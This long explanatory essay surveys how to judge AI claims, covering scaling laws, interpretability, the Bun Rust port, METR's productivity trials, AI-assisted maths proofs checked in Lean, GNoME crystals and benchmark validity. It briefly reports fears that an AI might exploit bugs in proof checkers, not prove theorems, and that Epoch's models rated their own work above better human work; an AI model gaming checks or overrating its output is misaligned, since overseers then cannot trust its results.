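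Theorists of learning try to prove what must be true of any system that learns in a certain way. They are well suited to assessing sweeping impossibility claims, such as Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, because they can work out which assumptions the claim needs. They have had more trouble explaining the networks people build. In classical theory, a learner does well on new examples when it can fit only a limited range of patterns. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a set of training pictures with random ones, and standard image networks memorised the random labels perfectly. The same networks did well on new pictures when trained with correct labels, so a limited capacity to fit patterns could not explain their success.

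### The alchemy dispute

Researchers quarrelled publicly in December 2017 over the gap between training neural networks and explaining them. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). One of his examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers and makes training much faster. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. Rahimi complained that the field repeated this explanation without a theorem or an experiment to support it.

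In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht and Rahimi (2017) explained that they used "alchemy" to mean a way of working that gets practical results, not as an insult. They wanted to start a conversation about the growing gap between those results and the field's understanding of them.

Yann LeCun took Ali Rahimi's talk as an insult. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. The steam engine, for example, came before thermodynamics. He also complained that machine-learning researchers had largely abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training them would work, although they performed well in practice. He compared using only methods that come with a theory to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

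LeCun was right about how to make progress, because researchers would not have today's models if they had waited for a theory. But Rahimi's complaint about explanations also held up well. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added noise to a network after the batch normalisation step, which made the signals unstable again, and the network still trained quickly. Engineers had been right that batch normalisation helped, but their explanation, that it stabilised the signals, was probably wrong. A builder's report that a method works therefore deserves much more trust than their explanation of why it works, especially when that explanation is used to support a prediction about what the method will do next.

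A theory matters most when failure would have serious consequences. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares the alchemy in machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman put it on a mathematical footing. For centuries, people designed ciphers that seemed secure until someone broke them. The designers were often very skilled, but they had no good way to tell a strong cipher from a weak one that nobody had broken yet.

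### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks specialist understanding has often misled AI researchers. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that search and learning, general methods that make use of more computing power, eventually work best by a large margin.

His explanation is that computing gets exponentially cheaper but looks roughly constant over the few years of a typical project. A researcher who wants results within that time does best by building in what human experts know. A decade later, computers are far more powerful, and a simpler method that can use the extra power does better. In the 1970s, for instance, speech researchers wrote programs based on what they knew about words and the human vocal tract, and statistical methods that relied on much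 less knowledge of speech outperformed them. McCarthy made the same kind of mistake when he believed that chess programs would need the patterns human players use.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within a week, arguing in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successes Sutton credited to computing still took a great deal of human ingenuity. People had designed image-recognition networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, and had collected and labelled the training images. On this view, human knowledge moved to a different part of the work.

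Both seem right, and they disagree partly about what to count. Sutton gives good grounds for discounting a specialist who says that AI can't do a job because it lacks the specialist's concepts. Chess players and linguists have said this and been wrong. But the essay doesn't show that bigger language models will lead to AGI, though people often cite it as evidence that they will. Sutton chose his cases after it was known which methods had won, and his lesson doesn't identify the next one. He is pursuing a different approach himself. Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces a company he has founded with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They call training on synthetic data, which laboratories use widely, "a big mistake".

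### Scaling laws

Engineers who train language models do have one dependable way of looking ahead. Before each token of a text, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and found that, with enough data and training time, the loss closely followed a simple formula:

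L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions, and Nc is a constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their results. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. If a model has a loss of 3, it gives the correct token a typical probability of e^−3, or about 5%. With ten times the parameters, the loss would be about 2.52 and the typical probability about 8%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

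Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent in their scaling law, 0.076, but did not derive it from a theory. Sailors also relied on measurement to make useful tide tables long before Newton explained tides, and the tables worked as long as the harbour stayed the same. Likewise, an engineer can use a scaling law with confidence for a somewhat larger model of the same kind, but has less reason to trust it when the data or the training method changes.

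Nobody can tell from the formula which abilities will appear. An improvement from 5% to 8% in predicting the next token could mean that the larger model can add five-digit numbers, or only that it spells better. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but that some abilities remained hard to predict. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that year that the scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden new skill. If only fully correct answers count, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time scores about 3%, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%.

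The original numbers did not last long. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a laboratory with ten times the computing power to make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but about a fifth as much text, and cost about as much computing to train. Their formula was

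L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is a floor that the loss cannot go below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong in how it adjusted the learning rate during training. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues found that this hardly mattered and blamed other details, including how Kaplan's team had counted the computing done in the network's last layer. Experienced engineers had needed about two years to find out why two sets of careful measurements disagreed.

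Laboratories now often train small models on far more text than Hoffmann's formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Since 2024 they have also improved models by using more computing for reinforcement learning and by letting models reason for longer before they answer. OpenAI published curves for these methods too, but those curves show scores on particular tests and have a shorter history.

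Theorists have partial explanations for the original curves. Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the need for each further skill falls off in a regular way, so does the loss. Other theorists connect the exponent to the number of independent ways the data vary. These ideas explain the shape of the curve, and its slope in some simple cases, but in 2026 engineers still plan a large model mainly by training smaller ones and extending the line. A forecast that more computing will bring AGI therefore has good evidence that more computing lowers the loss, but it needs separate evidence that a lower loss will lead to human-level ability.

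### Looking inside trained models

Interpretability researchers try to close the gap between skill and understanding by studying what happens inside a trained network. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that outsiders are often alarmed, and rightly so, to learn that AI companies do not understand how their own systems work. He hoped for something like a highly accurate MRI scan of a model, and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

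Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction. Its long-term aim was to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into components and describing how they interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This has proved difficult, and in December the team said that it now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text, but it does not yet consider those tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team also changed direction because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it expects that people who read only the written reasoning will miss more.

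Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and other colleagues, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. These teams can inspect their companies' models directly, so lack of access probably doesn't explain why they understand so little.

Some researchers think the pessimism has gone too far. The units of a network, called neurons, often seem to respond to unrelated things, and the usual explanation was that networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, argues that most of these mixtures make sense. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates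 that in one model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative signals separately, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give this some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose.

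Reactions to the essay were mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata are probably measuring different things. A person could know what makes each neuron respond and still be unable to explain why billions of them together produced a particular answer. Claims about the mechanisms behind AGI require an understanding of how neurons produce answers together.

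### What the Bun port revealed

Working with a model can reveal abilities that even the person doing the work did not predict. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in a programming language called Zig. Zig programmers must release memory that a program no longer needs, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program runs, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought rewriting them would take a small team a year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he recounts trying it with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He did not expect it to work, but the rewrite took 11 days.

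He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical pieces of Zig, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. Early on, the copies kept undoing one another's work, and Sumner had to rewrite their instructions. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. He merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

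A skilled user could check part of this story. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which Sumner said now ran on the port. He found a Bun version number higher than any the project had publicly released. This is good evidence that Anthropic was using a new version of Bun, but it doesn't show how good the code is.

Judging the code takes an engineer who knows both Zig and Rust. The port introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, and most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside one kind of check, while Rust leaves the similar-looking check out of the finished product, along with any useful work inside it.

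The port also had a combination of advantages that few software projects start with. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had tests with more than a million individual checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig. Sumner knew the code extremely well and could see when the process, rather than a single line, needed fixing. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The port is strong evidence that AI could do a huge, well-specified job in May 2026, but much weaker evidence about jobs where nobody can say in advance what a correct result looks like.

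Sumner's estimate of a year's work for three engineers is a guess about something that never happened, and it may be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite expected to take nine months can take more than two years because the old program keeps gaining features. If Sumner's estimate were five times too high, the port would still have been more than six times faster. Most reports of AI speeding up work describe much smaller gains, so errors of this kind can change their conclusions.

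### METR's developer trial

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measured how large those errors can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Random assignment then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

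The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts, who knew the study's design, were further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers recorded their own working time, so they may have known quite accurately how long each task took. But they couldn't observe how long a task done with AI tools would have taken without them, or the reverse. Programming skill does not help much in estimating that, and the machine-learning experts' knowledge of models did not help them either. Becker and colleagues also analysed 143 hours of screen recordings and found several likely causes of the slowdown, including the developers' familiarity with their code and the size of the projects, so a newcomer to a small project might well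 have saved time.

The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The finding also conflicts with some earlier experiments. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a set task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. METR (2025) thought its trial's more reliable lesson was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, and suspected that "AI slows down developers" might not be true in general.

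The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown should not be read as describing current AI. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges still included no effect. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. These were probably the people and tasks with the most to gain. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

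That means relying heavily on self-reports, such as Anthropic's reports of how much AI speeds up its own staff. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for the value of the work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. People can get through three times as many tasks without tripling the value of their work if the extra tasks matter less. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it looked at, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier trial in mind.

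## When does judging a claim require a specialist in the field being tested?

The developers in METR's study misjudged how fast they worked, but they could tell whether the finished code was good. AI companies now also announce results in mathematics, chemistry and medicine, and the people who built the model often can't judge those results.

### Two claims about Erdős problems

In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website listing mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 1,217 problems there, 652 of them unsolved. In October 2025 another mathematician, Mark Sellke, wrote that GPT-5 had helped find solutions to ten that were "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved"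 problems. Other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim.

Fortune (2025) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Bloom had not known about them, and The Decoder explains that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. An expert on neural networks could have studied GPT-5's answers without noticing anything wrong, because the mathematics was fine. Bloom could see the problem because he knew what "open" meant on his site, and Sellke had worded his claim carefully enough to fit that meaning. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model can prove anything new.

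The unit distance result of May 2026 was a real discovery. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The number of pairs on the grid grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n increases. OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement", meaning that the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount however large n becomes.

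This time OpenAI had consulted outside mathematicians. Nine of them, including Tim Gowers, Noga Alon and Will Sawin, wrote a companion paper that verified and refined the result, according to Live in the Future. The model used algebraic number theory, which few geometers know, so a specialist in the problem's field might have struggled to check the solution alone.

The mathematicians also knew how much the result mattered. Gowers called it a milestone in AI mathematics, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that excited him for its own sake, as Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports. But several of the experts OpenAI consulted noted that a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample, according to Scientific American's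 *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Someone outside the field probably wouldn't guess that the two answers differ in this way.

Some results take far less expertise to check. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions that move every point in space according to polynomial formulas. It says that if a certain determinant, which measures how the function stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then no two points end up in the same place. A good undergraduate can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and substituting two points into the formulas. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that by the time he woke up, someone had already checked Alpöge's counterexample in the proof assistant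 Lean.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura began it in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that software works correctly (Computational Complexity, 2026). A small program called the kernel must accept each step, so people can know that a proof is valid without following it, though they still have to find out what it proves.

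In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, Buzzard sets out what to ask about a Lean proof, especially one by an AI:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that exact statement?
- Is the proof valid?

He illustrates the question about the statement with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem has a valid proof of a line or two but applies to no numbers.

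OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. When Buzzard wrote his post the next month, nobody had yet worked through these questions systematically for them. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and he notes that in around 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Both can be correct, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" may think that Lean checked the proof of the conjecture, when it checked only the corollary.

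Understanding the statement of a formalised theorem can itself take rare expertise. The company Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional cases, called the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. If a definition described the wrong group, the true one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. However, the proof could still work if a definition were too broad.

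Compiling is simpler but can take a lot of memory. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

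In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about quantum computers. Many of the best-known quantum speedups depend on a hidden pattern in the input. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could also be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs.

They turned this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum computer looks at its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), PSI gives the example

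f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₃ is 0.01.

Let v be the variance of a polynomial's value and d its degree. Under the conjecture, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, no matter how many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, simplify the polynomial and repeat until the remaining bits barely affect its value. The number of bits it reads grows only as a power of T, the number of queries the quantum computer makes, so the quantum computer has no exponential advantage on most random inputs.

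On the third day of its run, PSI's system, using an Anthropic model that is not public, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and the Lean proof checker accepted it. Li-Yang Tan of Stanford and three colleagues, who had proved a special case in August, read the proof and wrote an exposition of it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof himself and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof because Lean had accepted it and those specialists had understood it.

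However, Aaronson knew exactly what the theorem meant, and he had to correct Pedro Domingos, a well-known machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington. Domingos had told 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem rules out a kind of speedup that most specialists had never expected. It does not affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, which depends on a repeating pattern, or quantum simulations in physics and chemistry. Domingos could have accepted the whole proof and still misunderstood what it implied.

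A Lean certificate also doesn't show whether people can learn anything from a proof. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and considered many of its citations irrelevant. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) calling part of the construction "some alien craziness".

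Specialists can also point out when one of their own problems is less important than outsiders might assume. OpenAI solved a problem that Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, had left open in 2016. It concerned how quickly the chance of winning every round shrinks as players who share quantum states play more copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen calls the problem one of his favourites but does not rank it near the most important in his field. A tally of open problems solved by AI would count it the same as the much more important Unique Games Conjecture.

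### Navier-Stokes and Riemann

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a "blow-up" in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In a blow-up, the equations give a fluid infinite speed at some point. Whether this can happen is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians accepted the result as correct because the proof-checking program Lean had verified it.

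Specialists still have to say which result was proved. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists "Navier-Stokes forced blowup" among formalised theorems. "Forced" means something outside the fluid pushes on it. The official prize rules accept a breakdown under a suitably smooth force, but most people would picture a fluid left to itself, and a proof with a force does not settle the case without one. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who deserves the credit. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one, and that OpenAI denied this.

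On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that experts usually take months to check a major proof. Checking this one took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence that the proof was correct.

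They could be so quick because number theorists and Lean experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and dozens of people compiled the code. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

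Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become good at finding bugs, and that in 2026 people found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had never seen one try unless somebody asked it to. He wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the Lean community used it to check Alpöge's proof. The most important experts that day were those who knew how proof checkers are designed, and many of them did not need to know any number theory.

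Number theorists are now needed to extract the ideas from the proof. They had done this for an earlier AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But specialists could not predict from their knowledge of the subject how fast AI would improve at it. In July, Buzzard had told Fortune that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tended to fill gaps with plausible filler.

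### GNoME's crystals

Chemistry has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In November 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a system called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. They described this as a tenfold increase in the number of known stable materials. In its announcement, DeepMind compared it to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

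GNoME's developers calculated whether each crystal was "stable" by comparing its energy with the energies of competing compounds made from the same elements. If no mixture of those compounds has a lower energy, the crystal should not break down into them. AI experts could confirm that the neural network predicted these energies well, but they were less likely to know whether a chemist would consider the crystals new or want them.

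The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed part of the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once. Many were minor variations on known compounds, with one element swapped for a similar one, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials", because chemists usually reserve that word for substances with a use, and DeepMind had not shown one for most of these.

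Researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, choosing targets with the help of DeepMind's calculations. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the cases the robots had probably made a disordered version of a known compound. The calculations assumed perfect order, so they gave two similar metals separate, regular positions in the crystal, which made the compound count as new. Chemists who make these compounds often see such metals mix at random in real samples.

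Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. DeepMind stood by its claims, and Merchant and colleagues had pointed out that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. Those syntheses are good evidence for the stability calculations, but not for usefulness, because showing that a compound is useful requires making and testing it. GNoME produced a large list of candidates, and the chemists mostly objected to calling them discoveries.

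### Hinton on radiologists

Few people knew more about image-recognition networks than Geoffrey Hinton. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Even the longer deadline has passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. She cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, supervise scans, talk to patients and teach. Doctors may order more scans when reading them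 becomes quicker. Insurers and courts also still want a person to take responsibility for a missed tumour.

Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most scans together. A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women gives his defence some support. Kristina Lång and colleagues found that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and helped detect 29% more cancers.

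Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was about a whole profession, but his expertise covered about a third of what radiologists do. Many radiologists objected in 2016. They had careers to protect, which was a reason to treat their confidence with some suspicion. But anyone could spend a week in a radiology department and check their argument about what else the job involved.

### Epoch's own work

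Epoch AI avoided Hinton's problem by testing models on work its own staff do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to gather context and use tools. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

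*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

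An outsider could easily have missed these faults, because a research plan that recycles old ideas looks original to anyone who hasn't read the old ones. Epoch couldn't have left the grading to AI either, since the models rated their own output above better human work. Epoch's staff wrote the standard, so it may partly reflect their taste, and a small research group is not a typical employer. But they know both the models and the job unusually well, a combination Hinton lacked in 2016.

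### Knowledge of organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. If so, someone who has watched hospitals adopt new equipment may be a better judge of AI's effect on medicine than someone who trains models.

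Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that factories took decades to benefit much from electricity. Owners first replaced a single steam engine with a single electric motor and kept everything else the same. The big gains came after they gave machines their own motors, rearranged the factory floor and retrained the workers. An electrical engineer in 1890 could have described the motor perfectly without foreseeing these changes.

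The best reply is that AI that does most cognitive work could plan the change, write the software and train the staff, whereas electric motors could not rearrange a factory. New companies could also start with AI and take customers from slower ones. On this view, past delays came from how slowly people learn and coordinate, so historians of technology may be experts on a limit that will soon matter less. Some effects also hardly depend on adoption by ordinary firms. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't need the victim to reorganise, and AI companies are eager to use their own models for research.

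The reply is strong for AI that can do nearly everything, but it assumes that such AI exists. Until it does, people must do the parts of the reorganising that models can't. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and reorganising a hospital is very open-ended. Epoch's results fit that description, but they also suggest that slow organisations aren't the only obstacle. The models' work fell short even though Epoch's staff were keen to automate their own jobs and knew how to use the models.

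## Who can tell what a benchmark score means?

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had similar benchmark scores, but Astra did much worse on Epoch's own work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. People who train models are good at raising the scores, but working out what a score measures is a different skill. Psychologists and statisticians developed most of that skill, called psychometrics, over the past century for school exams and intelligence tests.

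### Construct validity

Nobody can measure reasoning ability directly, so testers infer it from scores on a chosen set of tasks. Psychometricians call the soundness of this inference construct validity, and they check it partly by comparing tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024, three tests of mathematical reasoning. If all three measure the same ability, models that score higher on one should tend to score higher on the others (convergent validity). Scores on tests of different abilities should correlate less strongly (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics test correlate as strongly with spelling scores as with scores on other mathematics tests, the test probably measures something broader than mathematics.

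For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts assess 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 35.2% of the papers compared the new benchmark with others for a similar ability, and 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused questions that were readily available, which can distort the result. For example, the question-writers for AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators, choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would cope with larger numbers.

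These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper includes no argument for its validity, but readers then have to supply that argument themselves.

### Leaked questions

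A model may have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training, which researchers call contamination. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably helped raise scores on GSM8K, a popular set of problems that they consider a generally valid test of school mathematics.

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for contamination by writing more than 1,000 new problems of the same kind and difficulty as the benchmark's. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems, but the leading models' accuracy hardly fell. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it explained little of the best models' success. Dismissing every high score as memorisation is therefore as large an error as ignoring contamination.

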